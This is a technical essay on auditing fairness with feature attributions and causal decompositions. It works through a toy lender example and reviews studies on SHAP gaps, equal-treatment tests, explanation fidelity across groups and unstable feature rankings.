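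The same thing can happen when someone else has already selected the data. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) uses the example of hiring data drawn mainly from union records. Liberals and people who get the job are both more likely to join a union, which creates a correlation in the records between politics and hiring that isn't due to discrimination. Suppose our lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.4 and gives the auditor only the approved applicants' files. In those files, 80% of group 0 and 57% of group 1 have a steady job, and the job gap is −0.046, more than five times the gap among repayers. An auditor who didn't know about the selection might conclude that the lender's use of job status favours group 0.

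### Decomposing rates of decisions

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues decompose rates, such as the approval rate or the true positive rate, in two stages. The groups are the players in the first stage. With two groups, the Shapley value of group 1 is

½ × (rate for everyone + rate for group 1 − rate for group 0),

and the value for group 0 swaps the last two terms. The difference between the two values is the difference between the groups' rates, so this stage restates the fairness measure. In the second stage, the features are the players. The auditor recalculates each group's value with only some of the features available, and a feature's contribution is its average effect over all the orders of adding features.

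The method drops the features outside a set. If we take this to mean refitting the lender's model without them and approving everyone who scores above 0.5, the gaps in percentage points are:

| | Approval rate | True positive rate | Repayment among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with income only | 50 | 43.75 | 0 |
| Gap with job only | 0 | −4.17 | 20 |
| Gap with both | 50 | 43.75 | 0 |
| Contribution of income | 50 | 45.83 | −10 |
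| Contribution of job | 0 | −2.08 | 10 |

Predictive parity holds exactly for this lender, yet the contributions in the last column are −10 and +10. A lender that knew only about jobs would approve everyone with a steady job, of whom 50% would repay in group 0 and 70% in group 1. Also knowing incomes removes that gap. Income thus causes the whole disparity in approvals, but it also makes approvals equally reliable in both groups. An auditor who made the lender drop income to equalize approval rates would create a 20-point gap in predictive parity.

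Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the method to census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their classifier used four features, and they decomposed its true positive rate, which was about 24 points higher for men than for women. The table lists contributions to each group's true positive rate as multiples of a random classifier's 50% rate, and we converted the differences into percentage points.

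| Feature | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 21.5 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 14.0 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 3.4 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −14.8 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | 24.1 |

They also provide a significance test, which divides a feature's estimated contribution to the gap by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Every feature's contribution except education's was significant at the 5% level. The test treats the trained classifier as fixed, so it accounts for chance variation in who is in the test set, but not for variation from retraining the classifier.

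The sizes also depend heavily on the rule for dividing credit. Under the equal surplus value, age contributes 41 points instead of 21.5, and the estimate for education becomes negative but is still not significant. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues handle such differences by running five rules and taking a majority vote. The vote is weaker evidence than five separate tests, because all the rules use the same data and one of them is the average of two others. It does support the signs for age, hours and marital status, which are the same under every rule, although marital status is not significant under one.

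The separate columns for men and women help predict what a remedy might do. Age raises men's true positive rate and does almost nothing for women's, so reducing its role could close the gap by harming men without helping women. Something similar happened when Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied a standard correction for equalized odds. The gap fell to about 2 points and was no longer significant. We calculate from their published counts that women's rate rose from about 60% to 66% and men's fell from about 84% to 69%.

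### Zero totals and substitute features

A total disparity of zero can also hide features that harm individuals. In one of the SHAP tutorial's simulations of credit applicants, the records understate women's job histories and how often women default. These errors push women's predicted risk in opposite directions, so the difference in average predicted risk between women and men disappears. The attribution gaps still show both effects. The understated defaults lower predicted risk through a "brand X purchase score", which the model uses because it is correlated with sex. Women who don't shop at brand X therefore get worse credit scores than they should, although women as a group do not.

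Some fairness corrections work by creating such offsets. *Explainability for fair machine learning* describes a census model corrected for demographic parity, in which the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly cancel those of marital status and the other features. The disparity is close to zero because the model uses sex to adjust the score.

Attributions describe the model as it stands, so they can't predict the effect of removing a feature and training a new model. Suppose our lender also knows who owns a home: 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of the rest, in both groups. This adds nothing once the lender knows an applicant's income, so home ownership has a weight of zero and no attribution gap. If the auditor has income removed, the refitted model is

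score = 0.24 + 0.32 × (owns a home) + 0.2 × (steady job).

Since 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 own homes, the average scores now differ by 0.128, all of it attributed to home ownership. Removing the feature to which the whole disparity had been attributed reduced the disparity by only 36%.

*Explainability for fair machine learning* reports a stronger case. Retraining the census model to suppress the influence of sex reduced its contribution to zero, but the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship increased to compensate, and the original and retrained models gave the same prediction for more than 98% of the test data.

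Substitution also makes it harder to identify what went wrong. In the SHAP tutorial, understating women's defaults caused no disparity when none of the inputs was correlated with sex. When the purchase score was available, the same error produced a gap on that feature, although the purchase data were correct. To find the cause of a gap, the tutorial suggests adding sex as an input and retraining. The gap on the purchase score then moved to sex, while the gap on job history stayed. The tutorial concludes that errors in the outcome labels caused the purchase score gap and errors in the job history feature caused the other.

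This conclusion does not hold in general. Suppose each year of job history lowers predicted risk by 0.04, and the records understate every woman's history by one year but record defaults correctly. A well-fitted model that uses sex as an input will compensate by subtracting 0.04 from women's risk. Job history then has a gap of +0.04 and sex a gap of −0.04, so the check would report an error in the labels even though they are correct. The tutorial warns that attributions can't distinguish women whose incomes are understated from women who really earn less. In both cases the gap is attributed to reported income, but correcting the records removes it only if incomes were understated.

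### Following causal paths

Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, object that dividing a disparity among features ignores how the features affect one another. Their example is COVID-19, which hit minority groups in the United States harder partly because those groups had less access to care. Poverty and food insecurity can both limit access but call for different policies, and an attribution to "access to care" would not separate them. They therefore apply the Shapley value to paths between the protected attribute and the prediction instead of to single features.

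A widely used alternative has three parts, which Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, calculate in a chain. They start with the average prediction for group 0 and change it in steps until it becomes the average for group 1:

- **Direct effect:** change people's group but leave everything else about them as it was.
- **Indirect effect:** let the variables that group membership influences, called mediators, change too.
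- **Spurious effect:** replace these people with the actual members of group 1, who may also differ in ways that group membership did not cause, such as age.

The changes add up to the whole disparity. Pan and colleagues point out that methods which follow only the effects of the protected attribute miss the spurious part of the disparity, so the contributions they compute don't add up to all of it.

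Plečko and Bareinboim applied this to the Broward County data, treating criminal history and charge severity as mediators, and age and sex as variables that race does not influence. The table shows differences between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with signs arranged so that each column adds up to the total, which we calculated ourselves.

| Part | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
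|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The adjusted predictions come from a model they built to remove the direct and indirect effects. They found a direct effect of 6 points, with a margin of error of 3, and conclude from it that the COMPAS predictions clearly violate the legal ban on treating people differently by race.

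The figure does not establish this, because "direct" means only that the effect does not pass through a variable in the dataset. If the questionnaire answers missing from the data differ by race, their influence on the score counts as direct even if COMPAS never uses race.

Whether our lender's disparity of 0.20 is indirect or spurious depends on the causes we assume. If employers pay members of group 0 less because of their group, the whole disparity is an indirect effect. If group membership doesn't affect income, and the two are correlated because both depend on where a person's parents lived, the whole disparity is spurious. The applicants, scores and attribution gaps are identical in both cases, so even an auditor who sees every input can't tell which case holds, let alone one who relies on the oblivious tests that Hardt and colleagues studied.

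Attribution gaps require no such causal assumptions, only a choice of output, baseline, version of SHAP and people to compare. But they don't explain why the features differ between groups. A causal decomposition needs a diagram of what influences what. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that ordinary data are enough to calculate all three parts if their diagram is right and has no hidden common causes. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that finer decompositions are more likely to need further assumptions, and that no data can reveal the effect on one individual, because nobody can observe the same person in two states at once. One response is to calculate a range for each effect instead of a single figure, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for a recidivism score.

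Causal methods also exist for error rates. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim address the criticism that tests of equalized odds ignore the mechanisms behind a disparity. Their measures, described in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), split the gap in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts. An auditor could use a causal diagram to recognise that the job gap among repayers arises from conditioning on repayment, since changing an applicant's group would not change whether they have a steady job.

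### Do causal paths remove the conflict?

Plečko and Bareinboim argue that demographic parity and predictive parity are "not really mutually exclusive", because each is one end of a range. Their proposal starts from the legal idea of business necessity, under which some laws excuse a disparity that a job requires. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives the examples of coding tests for software engineers and weightlifting ability for firefighters. Someone, such as a court, decides which causal paths from group membership are permitted. The effect of group membership on the prediction must then be zero along every forbidden path and must equal its effect on the actual outcome along every permitted path. Forbidding every path gives demographic parity, and permitting every path is supposed to give predictive parity.

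This is a better way to state the choice, because a court can accept one source of disparity and reject another. But the theorem still applies, and for our original lender the court must still choose between calibration within groups and demographic parity. If group membership affects income, this lender has only one path, through income. If the court permits that path, the lender can keep its calibrated scores and their gap of 0.20. If the court forbids it, the lender must score people on their jobs alone, which gives demographic parity but breaks calibration within groups.

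When there are several causal paths, permitting only some of them can give a compromise, but the conflict remains. Plečko and Bareinboim built models of the Broward County data for four sets of permitted paths. Forbidding every path gave the smallest difference in average predictions and the largest violation of predictive parity. Permitting the indirect and spurious paths gave the largest difference and the smallest violation, and the other two sets fell in between. Their data can't show which set is right, and they call the choice in their main example arbitrary. A causal decomposition therefore moves the conflict to the choice of permitted paths. It makes that choice more specific and ties it to reasons people can debate, but it doesn't settle disagreements such as whether a lender may use income.

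The claim about predictive parity also needs a qualification. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a score has predictive parity if it equals the true chance of the outcome given all the inputs. Their test is weaker, because it checks only whether average effects match. Suppose the lender that knows about homes but not incomes uses

score = 0.15 + 0.5 × (owns a home) + 0.2 × (steady job).

The two groups' average scores differ by 0.20, and so do their repayment rates. If income affects home ownership, both differences are entirely indirect. The score therefore passes the test when every path is permitted. But among homeowners without a steady job, who all score 0.65, 50% repay in group 0 and 59% in group 1.

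## What follows when attributions differ between groups?

When a feature's attributions differ between groups, the model may have applied one rule to people with different inputs, or it may have used a different rule for each group. The explanation may also describe the model less accurately for one group than for the other. These problems need different remedies, so an auditor has to find out which one is present.

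| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The groups have different inputs | Compare people from both groups who have the same inputs |
| The rule differs between groups | Look for interactions, where an input counts for more in one group or at one value of a proxy |
| The explanation is less accurate for one group | Measure separately for each group how well the explanation reproduces the model's output |

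For the lender, the 0.20 gap in income attributions arises entirely because the groups have different incomes, and it disappears among people with the same income. Explanation error doesn't contribute to the gap, because SHAP reproduces every score exactly.

Barach warns that comparing candidates with an average "conflates group membership with biased treatment". This is a fair concern for inputs that the model uses, such as income. But Barach applies it to decisions that use no protected information, where the problem can't arise because resetting an input that the model ignores leaves the score unchanged, whatever the new value is.

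### When the rule differs between groups

Popoola and Sheppard's survey gives an example of two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both are successful, but the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more for the other. Comparing only the decisions would not reveal this difference in treatment.

Averages can also hide such a rule. Suppose a two-rule lender uses the original formula, except that a steady job adds 0.1 to the score in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. Interventional SHAP then gives the job feature an attribution of +0.075 for group 0 applicants with a steady job and −0.075 for those without one. In group 1, the values are +0.125 and −0.125. The ratio between the groups is less than three to one because SHAP assigns part of the difference to group membership. Half of each group have a steady job, so the attributions average to zero in both groups.

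| | Income, original lender | Job, two-rule lender |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule differ between groups? | No | Yes |
| Attribution gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution in group 0 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Mean absolute attribution in group 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Mean absolute values do not show the original lender's income disparity, and signed averages do not show that the two-rule lender gives jobs three times as much weight in group 1. But mean absolute values are not a reliable test for different rules. They match for income only because exactly half of all applicants have a high income. With any other share, they would differ between the groups even under a single formula. Comparing the attributions of people with the same inputs correctly shows which lender uses different rules. Among applicants with a steady job, the two-rule lender's job attribution is 0.05 higher in group 1, while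 the original lender's is the same in both groups.

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, describe the same weakness in partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one input varies. Our two lenders would have identical plots for a steady job, with a rise of 0.2, but separate plots for each group would show rises of 0.1 and 0.3. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers whose chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other, and used separate plots to show such patterns. They also made one gender much less likely to apply (23% against 63%), so a model trained on applicants gave a misleading picture of the population. They doubt that an auditor who can only query a model can reach valid conclusions without considering where the data came from and what causes what.

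A regression can test for interactions directly. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, predicted high incomes in census data from sex, weekly hours and the product of the two. The product's coefficient was significant at the 10% level, so the relationship between hours and income appears to differ by sex. To test a model rather than the data, an auditor would fit the same kind of regression to the model's scores. The product of group and job would have a coefficient of 0.2 for the two-rule lender and zero for the original lender.

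The rule can also depend on a proxy. Suppose a "district lender" doesn't know applicants' groups but adds 0.1 for a steady job in the north of the city and 0.3 in the south. In group 0, 80% live in the north, and in group 1, 80% live in the south. Steady jobs are equally common everywhere. Two applicants with identical inputs always get identical attributions, so this lender passes a test that compares such applicants. But having a steady job adds 0.14 on average in group 0 and 0.26 in group 1, and the regression would reveal this difference.

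### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

The equal-treatment test of Mougan and colleagues can detect differences that averages miss. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into three equal parts, and train the model on one of them (unless it is already trained).
2. Compute SHAP values for everyone in the other two parts, and discard the attribution of the protected attribute.
3. Using one of these parts, train the inspector to predict people's group from their attributions.
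4. Using the remaining part, calculate the inspector's AUC and test whether it is significantly above 0.5.
5. If it is, look at which attributions the inspector relies on.

If the attributions are independent of the group, even the best possible inspector gives everyone the same probability, so its AUC is 0.5. Mougan and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because an inspector can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the larger group.

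They first tried the test on simulated data for 10,000 people, with three inputs, one of them correlated with group membership. When the outcome depended on all three inputs, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the outcome depended only on the other two, the AUC stayed near 0.5, while a classifier trained on the raw inputs gave a false alarm. The test therefore ignores information about the group that the model doesn't use.

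They then compared pairs of racial groups in US census data. These are some of the results, alongside the AUC of a classifier that sees only the scores:

| Prediction | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

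For income, every pair of groups had an AUC of about 0.6 or higher, significantly above 0.5 in all cases. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501. In the last two rows, the attributions distinguish the groups but the scores barely do, so an auditor who looked only at scores would have missed the difference.

### What a rejection establishes

If the test rejects equal treatment, the attributions differ between the groups. The original lender fails the test even though it applies one formula to everyone. A rejection therefore proves what Ferrara claims only if "treating groups differently" includes applying the same formula to people with different incomes.

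The AUC measures how well the inputs that the model uses reveal the group, not how much the difference in attributions matters. If the lender cut income's weight from 0.4 to 0.001, the groups' average scores would differ by only 0.0005. But income's attributions would still take one value for high incomes and another for the rest, so an inspector could still reach an AUC of 0.75. Two of Mougan and colleagues' results fit this. With linear models, switching between interventional and conditional SHAP changed the AUC by about one millionth, since both versions gave a linear inspector essentially the same information. Very shallow decision trees, which can use only a few inputs, had lower AUCs than more complex models.

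The last step of the test can mislead. Mougan and colleagues show that, for linear models and inspectors, an attribution's coefficient in the inspector is inversely proportional to the feature's weight in the model. For the original lender, income's coefficient is 1.25. If the lender gave income a tenth of the weight, the coefficient would be 12.5, so income would look ten times as important even though it affected the score a tenth as much. Mougan and colleagues single out education as a "highly discriminatory proxy" in the income data by comparing the inspector's coefficients with those for random groups. This comparison doesn't remove the inverse dependence on weight, so it can't show that education contributes most to the disparity in scores. Attribution gaps are better suited to that question.

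If the test doesn't reject, the inspector may have been too weak. For one boosted-tree model of income, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression. Logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues use in their main experiments, can fail completely on their own coin-flip example, because group membership depends on whether two flips match and a weighted sum of the two attributions can't capture that. Logistic regression would also miss the two-rule lender's treatment of jobs. It would reach an AUC of 0.75 from income alone, whereas a more flexible classifier could identify everyone's group from the size of their job attribution.

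An auditor can tell differences in inputs from differences in rules by training two flexible classifiers to predict group membership, one from the inputs without group membership and one from the attributions. Attributions calculated from those inputs alone can't predict group membership better than the inputs do. If the attributions predict it better, the model must use group membership or something else missing from the list of inputs. For the original lender, both AUCs are 0.75. For the two-rule lender, the AUC is 0.75 from the inputs and 1 from the attributions. Mougan and colleagues train both kinds of classifier but don't draw this inference, which is our own. The test wouldn't catch the district lender, whose rule depends on a recorded input.

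### When the explanation is less accurate for one group

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, provided early evidence that explanations can be less accurate for some groups. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple substitute model. They measured fidelity, which is how often the explanation gives the same prediction as the model it explains, and compared it between groups. With LIME, the average gaps in percentage points were:

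| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's linear models suit logistic regression better than a neural network. SHAP's gaps were zero when it used all the features, as its efficiency property guarantees. The gaps grew when the researchers kept only some of the features, as people often do to make explanations readable.

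The two-rule lender shows that leaving out features can make explanations less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose an auditor shortens each explanation to the baseline plus the income attribution, which gives 0.3 or 0.7. This total differs from the actual score by 0.05 on average in group 0 and by 0.15 on average in group 1. For the original lender, the difference is 0.1 for everyone.

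Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that the disparity in an explanation's predictions differs from the disparity in the model's predictions by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. The shortened explanation overstates the two-rule lender's scores by 0.05 on average in group 0 and understates them by 0.05 in group 1, so it shows a difference in average scores of 0.20 when the real difference is 0.30. An auditor who checked only accuracy averaged over everyone could easily miss this.

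Based on a simulation of law school admissions, unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. This is a rough guess, since the simulation's figure for how explanations affect people's decisions comes from studies of a different task.

Making the model fairer didn't reliably narrow the gap in explanation fidelity between groups. Training the bar exam network to reduce its demographic parity gap cut the fidelity gap of a decision-tree explanation from 7.4 points to 0.8 when fidelity was measured by accuracy, but raised it from 5.8 points to 7.0 when fidelity was measured by AUC. An auditor therefore has to choose a fidelity measure that suits how people will use the explanations.

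### What later work confirmed and revised

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, written at the same time, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing explanations across groups on fidelity, stability, consistency when someone requests the same explanation repeatedly, and sparsity, meaning how few features an explanation uses. They don't consider unequal sparsity a problem in itself.

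Mhasawade and colleagues looked for the causes of unequal fidelity by simulating 20,000 people and explaining the resulting models with LIME. The largest gap, 27.6 percentage points, arose when the relationship between an input and the outcome differed between the groups. When the training data covered only part of one group's range of inputs, the gap reached 4.5 points. Unequal group sizes or a missing input produced gaps of at most 1.6 points. In the census data, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained even with equal numbers of men and women.

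In the simulations, when the network didn't use group membership, the gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the least accurate explanations was not always the minority. These results weaken a common account, given by Popoola and Sheppard, that explanations are poor for minorities because the model has few examples of them to learn from. Collecting more data on a small group may therefore do little if the model is hard to approximate for another reason.

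Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found gaps in language models too. They tested six explanation methods on five small models, using seven measures of explanation quality, and found a significant gender difference in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. SHAP was among the methods with the most differences, so the earlier study's finding of no gaps for SHAP doesn't hold for other measures, such as how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

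Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the differences, because the differences persisted when they trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced data. We doubt that the experiment can show this. The task was to identify the gender in a sentence. Balanced data rule out many biases, but a model trained on them could still do this task by detecting male words and predicting "female" whenever it found none. It would then use different evidence for the two genders, so accurate explanations would differ too.

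Companies can also have a language model turn SHAP values into a written explanation, which can introduce further differences between groups. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this with five language models and 400 people who had received unfavourable predictions about credit, work or education from models that did not use protected attributes. For each person, the researchers generated one narrative with the protected attributes disclosed, one with them withheld and others with one of them swapped. This let them separate the effect of the attribute itself from the effect of the person's other characteristics.

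Both effects occurred. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The same error affected young employees, and relabelling them as older barely changed the accuracy of their narratives (34% before and 32% after). The model made this mistake regardless of group, but some groups were more likely to have this level of experience. The two most accurate models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant disparities in accuracy.

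Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, did respond to race itself. In 38% of its narratives for non-white law school applicants, it stated that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The statements took up space, and non-white applicants' narratives covered only 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when race was withheld. Checking the accuracy of the SHAP values would not have revealed either problem.

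### Which inputs count as relevant?

Comparing people with the same inputs requires a decision about which inputs have to match. Popoola and Sheppard build this into their definition of explanation fairness, which they call conditional invariance:

P(E(X) ∈ · ∣ X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · ∣ X_rel = x, A = b) for all x, a and b.

Here E(X) is a person's explanation and X_rel is the set of task-relevant inputs. Among people with the same relevant inputs, every explanation must be equally common in every group. The verdict on each of our lenders depends on what counts as relevant:

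| Inputs counted as relevant | Original lender | Two-rule lender | District lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs except group | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Income and job | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Job only | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| None | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

If no inputs are relevant, the definition becomes equal treatment. If all inputs are relevant and the model doesn't use the group, exact SHAP values always pass, because people with the same inputs get the same explanation. Popoola and Sheppard say that comparing distributions makes their condition meaningful even for methods that always give the same explanation for the same inputs. But this is true only if the auditor leaves out some input that affects the explanation.

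They define the relevant inputs as everything except the protected attribute and its proxies. This definition doesn't settle the lender's case, because income is both a proxy and a good predictor of repayment. The lender fails if the auditor excludes income as a proxy and passes if the auditor includes it as relevant to repayment. Ferrara describes a related test of whether a ranking still depends on the group after accounting for task-relevant inputs. The test can separate legitimate from illegitimate influences only after someone has decided which inputs are legitimate.

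Popoola and Sheppard also propose five axioms as minimal requirements for any explanation system in a high-stakes field. One requires explanations to be distributed similarly across whole groups, without matching people on relevant inputs. The original lender can therefore satisfy their definition but violate this axiom. If the explanations are SHAP values and the tolerance is zero, the axiom amounts to equal treatment, so no model calibrated within groups can meet it when base rates differ.

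### Can data alone show whether explanations are fair?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that explanation fairness can't be determined from observational data without causal assumptions. They reason that an auditor would need to compare a person's explanation with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group, and nobody can observe both.

Their definition instead compares different people who have the same relevant inputs. An auditor who knows these people's inputs, groups and explanations can estimate both sides of the equation. The main requirement is that enough people in each group share each combination of relevant inputs. All four combinations of income and job occur in both of the lender's groups, so once someone has decided which inputs are relevant, the auditor can check whether the definition holds without any causal assumptions.

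The claim is correct for a stronger, causal question. Suppose a low-income applicant from group 0 asks what explanation they would have received if they had been in group 1. If only the recorded group changes, the auditor can answer by rerunning the model. But if being in group 1 would also have raised their income, the answer depends on how group membership affects income, which the auditor can't learn from the lender's data.

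Their formal proposition has a different problem. Its proof uses a deceptive model and a fair model that receive the same explanation at every point the auditor examines. Conditional invariance is a property of the explanations, so at those points either both models satisfy it or both violate it. The construction does show that a model can make unfair decisions while its explanations look fair, so an auditor who finds matching explanations still has to check the decisions.

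## What follows when attributions differ between equally accurate models?

Suppose the lender also records a postcode band, which is 1 for the richer parts of the city and 0 for the rest. In every record, this band matches income: people with high incomes live in the richer parts, and nobody else does. The lender can then move weight from income to postcode without changing a single score:

score = 0.2 + w × (high income) + (0.4 − w) × (richer postcode) + 0.2 × (steady job)

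Whatever the value of w, every applicant on record gets the same score as before. Accuracy, calibration, approval rates and error rates are therefore the same too. But interventional SHAP depends on the formula, so the attributions change:

| Lender | Income gap | Postcode gap | Job gap | Mean absolute attribution (income, postcode, job) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income lender (w = 0.4) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20, 0, 0.10 |
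| Even split (w = 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Postcode lender (w = 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0, 0.20, 0.10 |

The gaps add up to 0.20 in every row because the scores are the same. The split between income and postcode depends only on w, which the records cannot determine. The value of w can also fall outside the range from 0 to 0.4. With w = 0.6, postcode has a weight of −0.2, and the gaps are 0.30 for income and −0.10 for postcode.

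Conditional SHAP doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the scores of real applicants. It gives income and postcode a gap of 0.10 each, whatever the value of w. For the same reason, it can't show which of the two inputs the formula uses.

Statisticians call the models that predict about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set. Our lender's Rashomon set contains the formulas for every w. Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated features have a similar effect. Which of the models a lender gets can depend on the random numbers used in training.

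### No ranking fits every good model

Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about this ambiguity. They consider three properties that a ranking of features by importance might have:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a model, the ranking for that model puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
- **Total:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (They call this "complete".)

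No ranking can be faithful, stable and total if two of the models put the same pair of features in opposite orders. In the lender example, a total ranking must put either income or postcode higher. If it puts income higher and is stable, it also puts income higher for the postcode lender. But postcode has the larger attribution in that lender's model, so a faithful ranking must put postcode higher, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts postcode higher, the same argument leads to a contradiction for the income lender.

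Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer. The proof assumes nothing about the models or the attribution method except that two models have different attributions. The theorem is therefore very general, but also close to a restatement of its assumption, as they acknowledge when they compare it with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. It is harder to determine when attributions do differ between equally good models.

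Attributions can differ between equally accurate models if two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them throughout the data would leave its statistics unchanged. If a model relies more on one of these features, exchanging their roles in the model produces another that is exactly as accurate but relies more on the other feature.

Whether training produces both models depends on the method. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence. When two features are correlated and the first tree uses one of them, it captures much of the information they share, so later trees gain less from using the other. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the first feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that would be 5.3, but in their simulations the corresponding ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5,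 depending on the depth of the trees. Random forests build their trees independently, so the attributions of interchangeable features become more similar as the number of trees grows. Their order can still differ between forests, but this matters little when the attributions are nearly equal.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that standard training methods produce each order half the time whenever features are correlated. This claim is much less secure than the ranking theorem. It requires that training almost never gives two features exactly equal attributions, and they call their argument for that step informal. Their simplified model of boosting contradicts this requirement, since any two of three interchangeable features tie a third of the time. Two features also tie, at zero, if training uses neither of them. Even without ties, the two orders are equally likely only if the features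 are interchangeable in the data, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee.

### When is a proxy audit a coin toss?

The ranking theorem doesn't need the informal step, but their theorem about fairness audits relies on it. An auditor examines one trained model and flags a proxy if it ranks above a particular unprotected feature. There are two conditions:

- The proxy and the other feature are strongly correlated.
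- Their average attributions over many retrained models are close, compared with how much the difference between them varies from one retrained model to the next.

The auditor flags the proxy with a probability of about one half, so two auditors who examine separately trained models disagree about half the time.

The proof establishes this only when the two averages are equal. At the usual 5% significance level, the second condition allows them to differ by almost two standard deviations, and with a difference that large the audit is far from a coin toss. We calculated the figures below from Caraker and colleagues' formula for how often rankings flip, which assumes roughly normal variation.

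| Difference in average attribution, in standard deviations | Chance that one model ranks the more important feature higher | Chance that two audits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 1.9 | 97% | 6% |

They also extend the result to several protected attributes. If each of three attributes has an unstable proxy, they calculate a (1/2)³, or 12.5%, chance that all three findings are correct. This assumes that the findings are independent, although they all come from the same trained model. If postcode were the proxy for both race and religion, and the auditor compared it with income each time, the two findings would always agree, so the chance that both were correct would be one half, not one quarter. The calculation also assumes that each pair of features has a correct order. If two features are equally important on average, there is no correct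 order for the training process, and the correct order for any single model is whatever its attributions show.

### A resemblance to the fairness theorems

Caraker and colleagues describe their ranking theorem as "structurally analogous" to the fairness theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. In each case, several desirable properties can't all hold at once, and giving one up makes the others possible. But the ranking theorem doesn't derive from the fairness theorems, and either kind of conflict can occur without the other.

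Suppose high incomes were equally common in both of our groups. The base rates would be equal and the lender would meet every outcome criterion, but the choice of w would be just as arbitrary. Now suppose the original groups apply to a lender with no postcode data. Income and job are independent, so only one set of weights fits best. With enough data, every retrained model would rank income first, but calibration and class balance would still conflict.

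Attribution gaps connect the two subjects. If a model is calibrated within groups, its gaps must add up to the difference in base rates. Retraining can therefore change how much each of our lender's features contributes to the 0.20, but not the total. The AUC of Mougan and colleagues' inspector is also stable, at 0.75 for every w, because at least one of the two attributions always reveals the applicant's income.

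### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 boosted-tree models on each. They called a pair of correlated features unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. At least one pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68%). The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

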